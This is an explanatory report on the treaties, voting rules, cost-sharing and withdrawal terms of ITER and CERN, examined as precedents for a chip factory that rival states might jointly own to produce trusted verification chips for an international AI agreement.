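# ITER and CERN as models for a chip factory jointly owned by rival states

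## What ITER and CERN are, and why a joint chip factory invites the comparison

ITER is an experimental nuclear fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. It belongs to the ITER Organization, whose members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. It has 25 member states, nearly all European. Treaties established both institutions, and several governments share the cost of each one's machines.

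People who think about how states might agree to limit artificial intelligence (AI) have invoked both ITER and CERN. Suppose, for example, that the United States and China agreed to cap the AI systems they train, and each relied on special chips to check that the other complied. Each would want to know who had made those chips. A chip factory, or fab, might be easier to trust if both sides owned it, and ITER and CERN are the obvious places to look for the rules it would need.

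ITER is the more direct precedent for joint ownership by rivals, because the United States, China and Russia are co-owners. Each has a seat and a vote on the governing council and pays a share of the costs. None of the three has ever been a member of CERN, although American, Chinese and Russian physicists have worked there in large numbers under separate agreements between their governments and the laboratory. CERN is therefore mostly an example of friendly states working with outsiders.

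### The reactor in Provence

ITER's machine is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that hydrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, according to the ITER Organization's *In a Few Lines*. The record for a machine of this type is 16 megawatts from 24 megawatts of heating, which the European tokamak JET reached in 1997. ITER is an experiment and will not generate electricity. Its seven members get knowledge from it, which they can all use at once, whereas a chip from a joint factory can be in only one country's data centre at a time.

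Assembly is going well by the current plan. On 25 and 26 November 2026, crews lowered the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core into its pit. The load weighed about 1,400 tonnes and had less than five centimetres to spare on each side at the tightest points, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The third section had gone in only a year earlier (ITER Organization, 2025). The last two should follow in the first half of 2027, after which crews must weld all nine into one sealed vessel.

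ITER is ahead of a schedule set in 2024, after the pandemic had closed factories and engineers had found defects in two critical components. Under that schedule, research starts in 2034 and the machine reaches full magnetic energy in 2036, three years later than in the 2016 plan. It starts running on its intended fuel, a mix of the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium, in 2039, four years later than planned in 2016.

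Evroux's *Nuclear fusion*, a 2026 briefing for the European Parliament, puts ITER's construction cost at €18 billion to €22 billion. A precise figure is hard to give because the members deliver about nine-tenths of the project's value as finished components, systems and buildings. ITER calls a share provided as goods or seconded staff instead of money a "contribution in kind". About 6,500 people work at the site, according to the ITER Organization's *FAQs*, most of them for contractors and other bodies. The organization itself had 1,092 staff at the end of 2025, according to its *Report on Human Resources 2025* (2026). The table shows those staff numbers beside the cost shares that Evroux gives.

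| Member | Share of construction cost | Share of operating cost | Staff, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 45.5% | 34% | 684 |
| China | 9.1% | 10% | 100 |
| India | 9.1% | 10% | 19 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 13% | 58 |
| Russia | 9.1% | 10% | 103 |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 10% | 73 |
| United States | 9.1% | 13% | 42 |

Six members pay equal shares of ITER's construction but have very different numbers of staff there. Almost four years after it invaded Ukraine, Russia had more than twice as many staff as the United States. It has kept its seat throughout, which Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) treated as an exception to Europe's break with Moscow. India's staff count of 19 understates its presence. Another 219 people work at ITER as project associates, on loan from institutes in the member countries, and 152 of them are Indian.

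The European Union takes part in ITER through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Britain belonged only through Euratom, so it lost its place in ITER when it left the European Union and Euratom in 2020. In 2023 its government decided not to pay to rejoin. ITER honours its existing British contracts but in general no longer hires British citizens or signs new deals with British firms. Switzerland, which had been out since 2020, returned through a new agreement with the European Union on 1 January 2026. ITER now counts 34 nations, which are the 27 EU states, Switzerland and the other six members.

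### From a summit to a treaty

Soviet and Western fusion scientists were already sharing results in the late 1950s. In 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed that fusion research was a promising way to ease tensions. That agreement led to INTOR, a plan for a shared reactor. Its teams met in Vienna two to four times a year but never reached the design phase.

ITER began at the Geneva summit of November 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan. Their closing statement called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in the field. Fusion was the last item on a long list that also included nuclear war and televised sports. According to the ITER Organization, both leaders wanted a way out of Cold War tension, and fusion was a good project for showing that. It presumably helped that a working fusion plant was decades away,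 so neither side was giving up an industry.

A year later the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and Euratom agreed to design the reactor together, and work started in 1988. Ten years later they had a design, and the United States left, though it stayed in the technology work until mid-1999. The Energy Encyclopedia's *ITER organisation* gives the projected cost as the reason it left. The other partners were short of money too, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, a German fusion laboratory. They redesigned the machine to make it cheaper and finished the new design in mid-2001.

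The United States rejoined ITER in 2003, after a panel convened by the US National Academy of Sciences strongly backed a return. The panel included fusion researchers, but scientists from neighbouring fields had the power to make the key recommendations, a sensible precaution against fusion researchers favouring their own field. The United States, the largest economy in the project, had left over cost. The other members carried on without it, and the project was less expensive by the time it returned. All of this happened before any treaty committed members to build the machine, and the rules on leaving are tighter now.

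Talks on building ITER began in November 2001 between Canada, Euratom, Japan and Russia. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) records that China and the United States joined in February 2003, South Korea joined that June, Canada withdrew that December, and India joined in December 2005.

By the end of 2003 the negotiators had a bigger problem than membership. Europe wanted the reactor at Cadarache in Provence, Japan wanted it at Rokkasho, and neither would yield. It took until 28 June 2005, at a meeting of ministers in Moscow, for Japan to accept the French site, and Europe paid for that acceptance in several ways:

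- Euratom and Japan would each put €339 million into a programme of joint fusion research on Japanese soil, called the Broader Approach.
- Euratom would support a Japanese candidate for director-general.
- Japanese suppliers would take over part of the components that Euratom had undertaken to provide, worth about 10 percent of construction costs.
- Euratom would accept a larger share of Japanese staff than Japan's 10 percent contribution warranted.

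The third item mattered most. Japan was already due to supply about a tenth of the reactor as its own contribution, so under the deal its industry would make roughly a fifth of the machine while its government paid for a tenth. Not every term had a lasting effect. The first two directors-general were Japanese, but at the end of 2025 Japan had only 5.3 percent of the staff, well under its share of the cost. Still, the bargain gives a rough idea of how much the winner valued hosting, since it agreed to the runner-up's demands for money, work and the top job in order to get the site.

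Ministers of the seven parties signed the ITER Agreement, the treaty that creates the ITER Organization, in Paris on 21 November 2006. The organization formally came into being on 24 October 2007, nearly 22 years after the summit, and construction began in 2010, about 25 years after it. States could hardly wait that long for a jointly owned fab if an AI agreement depended on it.

### The laboratory near Geneva

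CERN builds and runs particle accelerators. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, is a 27-kilometre ring in a tunnel under the French-Swiss border. Physicists used it to confirm the existence of the Higgs boson in 2012. The laboratory has more than 2,500 staff, hosts over ten thousand visiting researchers and spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Its published schedule had the collider stopping in mid-2026 for an upgrade of about four years.

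Twelve European states signed the CERN Convention in 1953, and it took effect in 1954. Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, describe the motive as catching up. Europe was losing its best physicists to America, and no European country could match the United States or the Soviet Union alone. Several of the founders had been at war with one another less than ten years earlier, so CERN is an example of former enemies building something together, but by then they were at peace and competing with the superpowers.

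Countries can now join CERN in several ways. Member states pay most of the budget, roughly in proportion to national income, and each has a vote on the CERN Council. Slovenia became the twenty-fifth member state in June 2025. Associate members contribute less and have no vote, and their firms can bid for a limited amount of CERN's business. India and Pakistan are both associate members, which is the closest CERN comes to including open rivals.

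Observers may attend the Council's open sessions but cannot vote. The United States has been an observer since 1997 and contributed about $530 million to the collider and its detectors. States with no standing on the Council can work with CERN under an international cooperation agreement, a renewable contract that normally lasts five years. China has such an agreement, as does the United States in addition to its observer status.

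CERN can part with an outsider on a five-year contract much more easily than with a co-owner. It suspended Russia's observer status in 2022 and let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in 2024. ITER had no such contract with Russia, which is one of its co-owners.

### Why it matters who makes the chip

An AI agreement between states that distrust each other is hard to verify. Suppose both promise not to train any AI model with more than a certain amount of computation. The training happens inside data centres, and nobody outside can tell what a given rack of chips is working on. Inspectors with full access could find out, but they would also learn how the inspected state builds its models, which it wants to keep secret.

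Ideally, a neutral inspector would see everything and report only whether the parties had complied. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust to do this, so they propose using hardware instead.

In their design, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with an auxiliary processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through that processor, so it can keep track of the chip's work. The processor also holds a secret cryptographic key, which it uses to sign statements about that work. For example, it might sign a statement that a certain model took fewer than a given number of arithmetic operations to train, without revealing the exact number. The other state checks the signature and learns only that fact. If anybody tries to open the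 enclosure, the device erases its key and can no longer sign statements.

The auxiliary processor is an example of a verification chip, which checks compliance with an AI agreement. Both sides must believe that such a chip has no hidden functions. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of the scheme is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. They want the design to be fully open so that experts from any country can audit it.

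An open design is not enough, because experts can audit the blueprint but cannot see whether the chip in the data centre matches it. The circuits are far too small. Whoever runs the fab could add a hidden circuit that leaks the signing key, and the state that knew about it could then forge its own clean record. A hidden circuit might also leak the other side's secrets or switch off its chips in a crisis. Chinese officials would have to worry about all of this if the chips came from an American plant, and American officials would have the same worries about a Chinese one. This is why Petrie and colleagues want a supply chain that every relevant party can accept as secure.

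Joint ownership is one way to produce chips that both sides can trust, since each would have its own people on the production line. Letting the other side's inspectors into an ordinary fab might also be enough, and specialists disagree about whether an agreement needs trusted chips at all.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

The phrase "CERN for AI" is popular but has no fixed meaning. In a 2023 course project, Wright complained that some proposals were vague and did not make clear whether they aimed at safer AI or more powerful AI.

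In Europe, calls for a "CERN for AI" are often about catching up, as the original CERN was for physicists. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues for a facility that would let Europe build its own leading models, and the same think tank's *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out an institutional plan. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI", and the Commission has since applied the comparison to a series of supercomputing centres and a set of research grants. Hoos and Irgens reject the label because none of these projects has a treaty, independence from the Commission or a single site. They are campaigning for their own version of a CERN for AI, but they are right about how the original is set up.

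Other versions reach beyond one continent. Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford argued for a multilateral research institute in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a plan to move the training of the most advanced models into one international facility. The plan also included a monitoring agency. Under the plan, only countries that made verifiable promises about their computing would be allowed to import chips in bulk.

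Brundage's plan in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* comes closest to a joint fab. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, imagines a growing coalition of companies and countries that would eventually develop advanced AI together, starting with secure chips and data centres. He mentions ITER only in a list of other possible analogies, alongside the International Space Station. For the chips, he suggests that governments push existing manufacturers to add security features and that the partners jointly research protection against tampering. The partners would pool money for data centres, but the plan does not include a chip factory.

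The best-known proposals use CERN's name for laboratories, computing centres and training runs, and would leave chipmaking to the companies that do it now. None of these is a plan for a fab that rival states would own together, though one may exist elsewhere in the literature.

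## Who owns the facility, who votes and who can leave

The states behind ITER own it only in a loose sense. They hold no shares, and the reactor belongs to the ITER Organization, which they direct through votes on a council. The rules are in the founding treaty, the ITER Agreement, which is reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The treaty gives every member a veto on the largest questions and gives nobody the power to expel a member. CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), lets majorities decide much more, including expulsion.

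### Who holds title to the machines

Article 5 of the ITER Agreement makes the ITER Organization a legal person that can sign contracts, hold and sell property, obtain licences and bring lawsuits in every member's territory. The organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) lists €8.61 billion of property, plant and equipment at the end of 2024.

ITER's members contribute mainly in components, so much of the plant originally belonged to someone else. The negotiators' draft rule, included in the European Commission's 2006 treaty proposal, transfers ownership of a component to the organization when the organization accepts it, unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. A government in a dispute with the others can in practice hold back a magnet still in its factory, but it has no right to take back one it has already handed over. At the end of the reactor's life, a member may ask for a component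 back if the organization has agreed in advance. The member then pays for the transport and takes on the radioactive waste.

The French state lends the land under the ITER reactor free of charge through its atomic energy commission, under a deed that initially runs to October 2042.

Ownership at CERN is more mixed. The Convention treats the accelerators, buildings and supporting apparatus as parts of CERN's own laboratories, and CERN owns the Large Hadron Collider. The detectors, the building-sized instruments that record the collisions, have many owners. Collaborations of universities and institutes from dozens of countries build them, and CERN and the funding agencies set out who will supply what in memoranda of understanding. An institute generally keeps title to the equipment it brings. The Convention has no provisions on these arrangements but leaves CERN free to organize such cooperation,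 and CERN (2017) lists collaboration on detectors as well as accelerators among the organization's tasks.

An American university can own part of a detector at CERN, although the United States has no vote on the CERN Council. A similar division of ownership might suit a chip factory. A joint organization could own the production line, and each rival could own the instruments it used to check the other's work.

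Having an organization own the plant also shields the governments behind it. Under Article 15 of the ITER Agreement, no member is liable for what the organization does. If the organization causes damage that costs more than its budget and insurance can cover, the members must consult about raising the budget, and they can raise it only unanimously. One government out of seven could therefore hold up compensation for the victims of a serious accident. Suing would also be difficult, because the organization has immunity that the Council can waive only unanimously.

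France gets the whole plant at the end of ITER's life. Article 16 of the ITER Agreement gives the organization up to five years after the last experiments to bring the facilities into an agreed condition, a step called de-activation. The organization then hands them to France, together with a fund to pay for decommissioning. In 2006 the negotiators estimated that de-activation would cost €281 million and decommissioning €530 million, in 2001 prices. France must use the facilities only for peaceful purposes and report on the progress of decommissioning to the members that paid into the fund.

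ITER's other members are unlikely to resent giving the machine to France when the project ends, because it will be radioactive by then and France will have to dismantle it. A chip factory might still be worth billions of dollars when its treaty ran out, so its owners would need to agree beforehand who would keep it. CERN's Convention comes closer to a usable rule. If the members dissolve CERN, any surplus goes to the states that are members at that moment, in proportion to everything they have paid in, so a state that left the year before gets nothing.

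### Which decisions one member can block

Members control ITER through the ITER Council, which normally meets twice a year. Each member sends up to four representatives, who take a single position. Article 6 requires unanimity for some decisions. On the rest, members must try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they take a weighted vote. The table groups the main decisions by voting rule, including a few for which other articles require unanimity.

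| Subject | All seven must agree | A weighted vote is enough |
|---|---|---|
| People | Appointing, replacing or extending the director-general; management structure and staff numbers | Senior staff; auditors; the management assessor |
| Money | Total budget for each phase; cost shares; loans and guarantees; arrangements for compensation | Annual budget, accounts and project plan |
| Plant and knowledge | Policy on peaceful use and export controls | Technical documents that supplement the design; buying, selling or mortgaging land and buildings; rules on managing intellectual property |
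| Outsiders | New members; cooperation with non-members | Agreements with the host state |
| The rules themselves | Voting weights; rules of procedure; staff and resource regulations; treaty amendments; extending the treaty | Setting up subsidiary bodies |

A single government can therefore block the replacement of the director-general, the admission of a new member or a change to any member's share of the cost, but it cannot block the annual budget or a new technical document on its own. In a factory for verification chips, the technical documents would be the sensitive item, because neither the United States nor China would rely on a chip whose design the other members had changed over its objections.

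Moving a component from one member's list to another's takes a weighted vote plus the consent of the members concerned.

The treaty requires only that the voting weights reflect contributions. The weights themselves are in the draft rules of procedure of April 2006, which the European Commission published with its proposal. During construction, Euratom has three votes and the other six members have one each, and a proposal needs six of the nine votes to pass. Euratom can therefore pass a proposal with the support of any three other members, and a proposal it opposes can pass only if all six of the others support it. Euratom, India, Japan and South Korea have six votes between them, so they could pass a proposal that the United States, China and Russia all opposed.

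Once the reactor is operating, Euratom has six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and the other four members two each. A proposal then needs 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members. The four-member condition protects the smaller payers, because Euratom, Japan and the United States have 12 votes but cannot pass a proposal without a fourth member. The United States, China and Russia together would lose to the other four members by 13 votes to seven.

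Weighted voting lets ITER resolve a deadlock between rivals only because other members can outvote them. If the United States and China were a factory's only owners and had equal votes, every decision would need both to agree.

The draft rules also let the chair circulate proposals in writing between meetings. A member that receives a proposal on an ordinary matter and does not answer within 30 days counts as agreeing. Matters that need unanimity require every member's written consent, so a member can block them by not answering.

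The draft financial regulations similarly let the organization keep committing funds if the Council has not adopted a budget when the year begins. It can commit a quarter of the previous year's total, plus a twelfth for each month that has passed, which reaches the full amount after nine months. A dispute over the annual budget would slow ITER down without shutting the site.

As host, Euratom also has a veto over decisions on health, safety, licensing, environmental protection and site security. The organization must follow French law in these fields, so without the veto the other members could presumably order it to do something illegal. France has no seat of its own on the Council because it takes part through Euratom. The limits of the veto are not always obvious. For example, a change to the reactor's vacuum vessel is a technical matter, which a weighted vote can settle, but it may also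 be a nuclear safety matter, which Euratom can veto.

ITER's members can also check on the organization from inside. Each has a seat on the Financial Audit Board, whose auditors report only to the Council and must not take instructions from governments. Seven auditors signed the opinion on the 2024 accounts in April 2025, including one each from the United States, China and Russia, according to the ITER Organization's report. Every two years the Council also appoints an independent assessor of the management, who has full access to staff, books and records. This is a modest precedent for joint inspection by rivals, since accounts are much easier to check than chips.

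### Majority rule at CERN

Each CERN member state has one vote, however much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority of the states voting, as long as more than half of those entitled to vote are present. With 25 members, 13 make a quorum, and seven of those 13 could pass such a decision.

Major decisions at CERN need the support of two-thirds of all member states, which is 17 of 25. These include appointing or dismissing a director-general, approving a new programme and setting the scale of contributions every three years. The budget needs two-thirds of the states that vote. Only a few decisions require every member state to agree, chiefly admitting a new state and amending the Convention.

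A CERN member can thus end up with a larger share of the bill than it voted for, which cannot happen at ITER. But the Council can cap the percentage that any state pays towards a programme, and any state in that programme can then veto a change to the cap. Members also choose which programmes to join, though each must take part in at least one of the basic programmes. They pay only for the programmes they join and, in most cases, vote only on those.

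A single member also has less say over when the Council meets at CERN than at ITER. Under CERN's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), an extraordinary session requires a request from the Council's president or at least five member states. At ITER, a single member can request one, but the request does not have to be granted.

### Disputes, arrears and expulsion

If two ITER members disagree about the treaty, Article 25 requires them to talk first. If that fails, either can ask the Council's chair to mediate. If the chair comes from one of the two sides, a representative of an uninvolved member mediates instead. The mediator must hold a meeting within 30 days, finish within another 60, and then issue a report with a recommendation. After that, the dispute can go to arbitration only if both sides agree, so a member that expects to lose can refuse.

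If CERN's Council cannot settle a dispute between member states about the Convention, the states have agreed that the case goes to the International Court of Justice unless they choose another method.

The ITER treaty's 29 articles also contain no procedure for expelling a member or suspending its vote, whatever it has done. The other members could try to add one, but the Council can only recommend amendments unanimously and every party must then ratify them, so the member they wanted to remove would have to agree to the change. They could end the treaty instead, but that also requires the agreement of all seven.

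An ITER member that stopped delivering components would breach its obligations but keep its seat, its vote and its vetoes. Neither the treaty nor the draft rules of procedure contains a penalty for arrears. A CERN member loses its vote once its arrears exceed its dues for the current year and the year before, unless two-thirds of the members accept that the cause was beyond its control. The same majority can end the membership of a state that fails to fulfil its obligations.

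CERN's expulsion clause applies only to a state that fails to meet its obligations under the Convention. Those obligations are mostly about money and cooperation, and they do not include keeping the peace with other members.

The lack of an expulsion clause would appeal to rivals, because the United States and China would each be unlikely to put billions of dollars into a factory if the other owners could expel it and keep the building. But it also means the members are stuck with one another if relations collapse, as ITER's other members have been with Russia since 2022.

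### Leaving ITER: notice in March 2026

Members can leave voluntarily, except Euratom, which has no right to withdraw from ITER because it is the Host Party. ITER's other six members have had that right since 24 October 2017, ten years after the treaty entered into force.

The United States is a realistic example. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed less money for ITER as part of a "reassessment of how the project fits" into American fusion strategy, according to the engineering magazine ENR. Proposing a cut is far short of leaving, but suppose the United States had sent a notice of withdrawal in March 2026.

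Under Article 26, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which a member gives notice. ITER's financial year is the calendar year, so with notice in 2026, the United States leaves on 31 December 2027. The date would be the same for notice at any time in 2026, so the wait is between one and two years. The withdrawing member keeps its seat and its vetoes until it leaves.

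A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction, including the components it has yet to deliver. ITER values components in a notional unit worth $1,000 at January 1989 prices. In 2006, for example, the negotiators allocated the United States about 8 percent of a list of components worth 3,020,700 units, or some 240,000 units. The ITER Organization (2025) reports that the United States had earned 110,427 units of credit for contributions in kind. If the allocation has not changed much, more than half was still to come. The remainder would be worth about €270 million at the 2024 rate of €2,082 per unit, and the United States would also owe its share of the cash for construction. The components may cost far more to make than the credit they earn.

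It is unclear whether a member that leaves must also pay its share of cost increases that the others approve after it leaves. The ITER Agreement leaves the organization to document the details of a withdrawal in consultation with the departing member. That consultation could become a long argument, since ITER's construction budget has repeatedly risen.

If the United States left ITER now, it would owe nothing for decommissioning, because only members that leave while the reactor is operating have to pay for it, and research is not scheduled to start until 2034. According to the 2006 drafts, a member that leaves during operation pays only the part of its share that has built up by its exit date. The full American share is €68.9 million, so the United States might owe about €34 million if it left halfway through the operating period, which is little compared with the cost of building the reactor.

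A member that leaves ITER saves mainly its share of the running costs, so leaving is a poor bargain for one whose main complaint is the cost of construction. On the 2006 estimate, the American share of operations is 24,440 units a year, or about €51 million at the 2024 rate. To save that, the United States would give up its vote and its place in the experiments a few years before the machine it had helped pay for began to work. It would keep its licences to the project's intellectual property after withdrawal.

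A member that leaves might refuse to pay. The others could demand talks and mediation, but arbitration would require the leaving member's consent. In practice, payment depends on whether that member cares about its reputation or its other dealings with the same governments.

A CERN member that gave notice in March 2026 would leave on 31 December 2027, the same day as an ITER member, but on easier terms. The CERN Convention does not require a departing member to finish paying for a machine unless the Council has set a minimum period for taking part in that programme. A departure is easier for CERN to absorb because its members contribute money, and the remaining states can make up a shortfall. If an ITER member leaves with a component half finished, there may be nobody else equipped to make it.

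### The treaty expires too early

CERN's Convention has no end date. The ITER Agreement does, and on the current schedule it arrives too soon.

The treaty entered into force on 24 October 2007, as the ITER Organization's *Status of Organization* confirms, and its initial 35-year term ends in October 2042. Article 24 reserves the last five years for de-activation, unless France agrees to a shorter period, so experiments would have to stop in October 2037. But according to Evroux, deuterium-tritium operation is not due until 2039, two years after that deadline.

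In 2006 the negotiators expected ITER to take 35 years, with ten for construction, 20 for operation and five for de-activation. Construction delays have since used up most of the 20 years planned for operation.

The Council can extend the treaty, by no more than ten years in total. It has to begin well in advance, because a special committee must first study the question and report on the state of the machine and the cost of continuing. Counting back from October 2042 gives these dates:

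| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2034 | Last date for the Council to set up the special committee, eight years before expiry |
| October 2035 | Last date for the committee's report, if the Council sets it up at the deadline |
| October 2036 | Last date for a unanimous decision to extend, six years before expiry |
| October 2037 | De-activation begins if there is no extension |
| 2039 | Planned start of deuterium-tritium operation |
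| October 2042 | Treaty expires if there is no extension |
| October 2052 | Latest possible expiry with the full extension |

The members must therefore decide by October 2036. On the current schedule, research will have begun about two years earlier, but the reactor will not yet have run on its intended fuel.

A full ten-year extension would move the end of experiments to October 2047, if the last five years still go to de-activation. That would allow about eight years of deuterium-tritium runs and about 13 years of research in all, compared with 20 in the original plan. Anything longer would need an amendment that every member ratifies. Without an extension, persuading France to accept a quicker de-activation would not help much, because even if de-activation took no time, the treaty would expire about three years after the deuterium-tritium runs began.

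In November 2024 the Council adopted the overall approach behind the current schedule, so the members are already working to a plan that depends on an extension they have not yet granted. They will probably grant it, since refusing would waste most of what they have spent. But any member can refuse in 2036, and each knows how much the others need its agreement. The treaty rules out an extension that would change the framework for financial contributions, which limits what a member can demand in return. But the Council can still change the cost shares by a separate unanimous vote, so a member could try to make that change a condition of agreeing to the extension.

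A fixed-term treaty would give the chip factory's members the same bargaining power, perhaps in a year when relations between them were very poor. The founders could avoid this with an open-ended treaty like CERN's, or with a term that renews automatically unless the members vote to end it.

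## How ITER's members pay in components

ITER's members pay for the reactor mostly by making its parts. Each member orders its share from its own companies, ships the parts to France and receives credit at a price that negotiators set years earlier. CERN's members pay in cash and let the laboratory place the orders. ITER's system allowed seven members to share one machine while spending most of the money at home. It also made the machine harder to build, which is only part of the reason it is late.

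### The shares

The members divide construction costs into elevenths. Euratom owes five of them, or 45.5 percent, and each of the other six members owes one, or 9.1 percent. They use elevenths because the shares they originally agreed to bear added up to 110 percent. According to the European Commission's 2006 treaty proposal, Euratom agreed to bear 50 percent of construction and the six others 10 percent each. The negotiators kept the extra 10 percent as a reserve, which the members would also share in elevenths if the Council unanimously called for it. A member that paid its share of both the estimated cost and the reserve would have paid exactly 10 percent of the original estimate, or 50 percent in Euratom's case. The actual overruns were far larger than the reserve.

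France, as the host state, pays about a fifth of Euratom's contribution, and the EU budget pays the rest, according to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017). Once ITER is operating, Euratom's share falls to 34 percent and the other members pay somewhat more. Europe therefore pays its largest share during construction, when its firms also have the most to gain.

The members supply about nine-tenths of the machine as components, but cash makes up more than a tenth of what they spend. The 2001 cost estimate put Euratom's contribution at about €1.7 billion in components and €1 billion in cash. Between 2007 and 2025, Fusion for Energy, Europe's agency for ITER, spent €7.5 billion on contracts and agreements, some of it for other fusion projects, and paid €2.9 billion in cash to the ITER Organization, according to its *Highlights 2025*. The cash pays for the organization's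 staff and for assembling the parts, so it matters more as assembly goes on. In 2023 the ITER Organization received €541 million in cash and only €82 million in kind.

### One piece of the vessel

By early October 2026, Europe had delivered the last of ITER's large components, a sector of the vacuum vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The vessel, the steel chamber where the fusion reactions take place, consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors weighing 440 tonnes each. Europe had worked on its sectors for 16 years.

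The sector's price dates from the design work that ended in 2001, during which an international team estimated what each part of the reactor was worth. ITER expresses these values in the ITER unit of account, a notional unit tied to 1989 prices. The unit's value rose from €1,690 in 2016 to €2,082 in 2024, but a component is worth the same number of units even if the price of steel doubles or the member's currency collapses.

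In 2006 the negotiators divided the reactor into about 90 packages and allocated them among the members. Europe was to supply seven of the nine vessel sectors and South Korea the other two.

Before a package becomes an order, the ITER Organization signs a procurement arrangement with the member's Domestic Agency, the body through which that member delivers its components. The arrangement sets the specification, the timetable and the credit. The ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie* reports about 140 planned arrangements and describes each signature as the result of months of joint work. Europe's Domestic Agency is Fusion for Energy, in Barcelona. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 27 March 2007 establishing the European Joint Undertaking* (2007) records that European leaders decided to put the agency in Spain at the 2003 meeting where they backed the French site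 for the reactor.

*Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) sets out the terms of a smaller order, under which the United States would supply two instruments for measuring the hot gas and the steel plug that holds them in one of the vessel's openings. The three items earn 4,455 units of credit, about €9.3 million at the 2024 rate. The plug also has to hold a European camera system, so the Americans must design it around an instrument that another member is making.

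The American agency earns its credit in instalments as it reaches agreed milestones. It must send the ITER Organization evidence that it has reached each milestone, but it does not have to show what the work cost. The organization has 45 days to reply, and if it does not, the agency gets the credit. If the organization refuses the credit, it must give reasons, and the agency has 30 days to submit a recovery plan that the organization agrees to.

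Each Domestic Agency uses its own staff and budget to hire manufacturers. Fusion for Energy, Europe's agency, hired a consortium of Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto to make Europe's sectors of the vessel. Each sector consists of four segments, which workers made in two Italian factories. Joining the four segments takes more than 1.6 kilometres of welding, and the finished sector has to be within a few millimetres of the design. Europe's sectors took more than two million hours of work.

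By 2016 some of the companies had what the European Commission called "serious and prolonged technical and organizational problems", and the ITER Council moved two of Europe's seven sectors to South Korea with Europe's consent. South Korea delivered its first sector in 2020 and its fourth in November 2024, almost two years before Europe finished.

The ITER Organization can also monitor components while they are being made. Under the treaty, each member hosts a field team from the organization to oversee manufacturing in that member's territory. Similar teams would be useful to a chip factory that took equipment from rival countries, because some kinds of tampering are easier to catch during manufacture than after delivery.

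The last sector travelled by sea to Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, and then overland to the site. Under the American arrangement, the Domestic Agency bears the risk of loss until the goods reach the site, although the host pays for the final leg from the port or airport. The organization inspects the goods and takes ownership after a preliminary acceptance, and more tests follow. If a part proves defective within two years or before the reactor first makes plasma, whichever comes sooner, the agency must repair or replace it free of charge. The organization must offer reasonable evidence that the fault arose in the factory and not in storage or assembly.

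If an agency cannot deliver and the two sides cannot agree on a recovery plan, the organization may cancel the arrangement, buy the part itself and charge the agency for everything, including administrative costs. This is stricter than anything in the treaty but has the same weakness, because an agency that disputes the bill can refuse arbitration.

### When a part costs twice its credit

Suppose a member owes a component valued at 10,000 units, or €20.8 million at the 2024 rate, but the manufacturer charges €41.6 million. The member pays the whole bill and still gets credit for only 10,000 units, because each party promised to deliver its components whatever they cost. If ITER had bought the component from a common cash budget, all seven members would have shared the extra €20.8 million, and this member would have paid one-eleventh of it, or about €1.9 million.

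Suppose this member's parts cost twice their estimate, while the other members' parts cost what was expected. Leaving out cash contributions for simplicity, say the reactor was expected to cost €11 billion, of which this member's share was €1 billion. The reactor now costs €12 billion, and the member pays €2 billion of it. That is 16.7 percent of the real cost, but the member still has 9.1 percent of the credit and the same single vote on the Council. A member with cheap and efficient factories can supply its full share for less than 9.1 percent of the real cost.

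The United States ran into this problem before it had signed the treaty. According to *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER* (2005), the Department of Energy originally put the American share at $513 million, about a tenth of the project's own $5 billion estimate. After getting estimates from American industry, it raised the figure to $792 million, including $101 million for a national project office. An allowance for surprises brought the total to $924 million, although the American share was still 10 percent.

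The ITER Organization adjusts members' credit each year for refinements to the arrangements and for design changes it has approved, but not because a manufacturer cost more than expected.

Paying in components gives every government a good reason to control costs in its own factories. But for the project's first several years, the ITER Organization had much less reason to avoid expensive design changes, because the Domestic Agencies paid for most of them.

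### Why nobody knows the total

The ITER Organization values components in its own unit of account, while the seven members pay for them in their own currencies and at their own wages and prices, so no single set of accounts shows the full cost of the reactor.

Outsiders can only estimate ITER's total construction cost. The ITER Organization once estimated it at about €13 billion by scaling up Europe's construction budget of €6.6 billion, assuming that all the manufacturing took place in Europe. Evroux gives a more recent range of €18 billion to €22 billion. But Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put the cost of Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. Europe is responsible for only 45 percent of the construction, so the auditors' figure and Evroux's must count different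 things. The auditors' figure probably covers more years and more kinds of spending, and it may use later prices.

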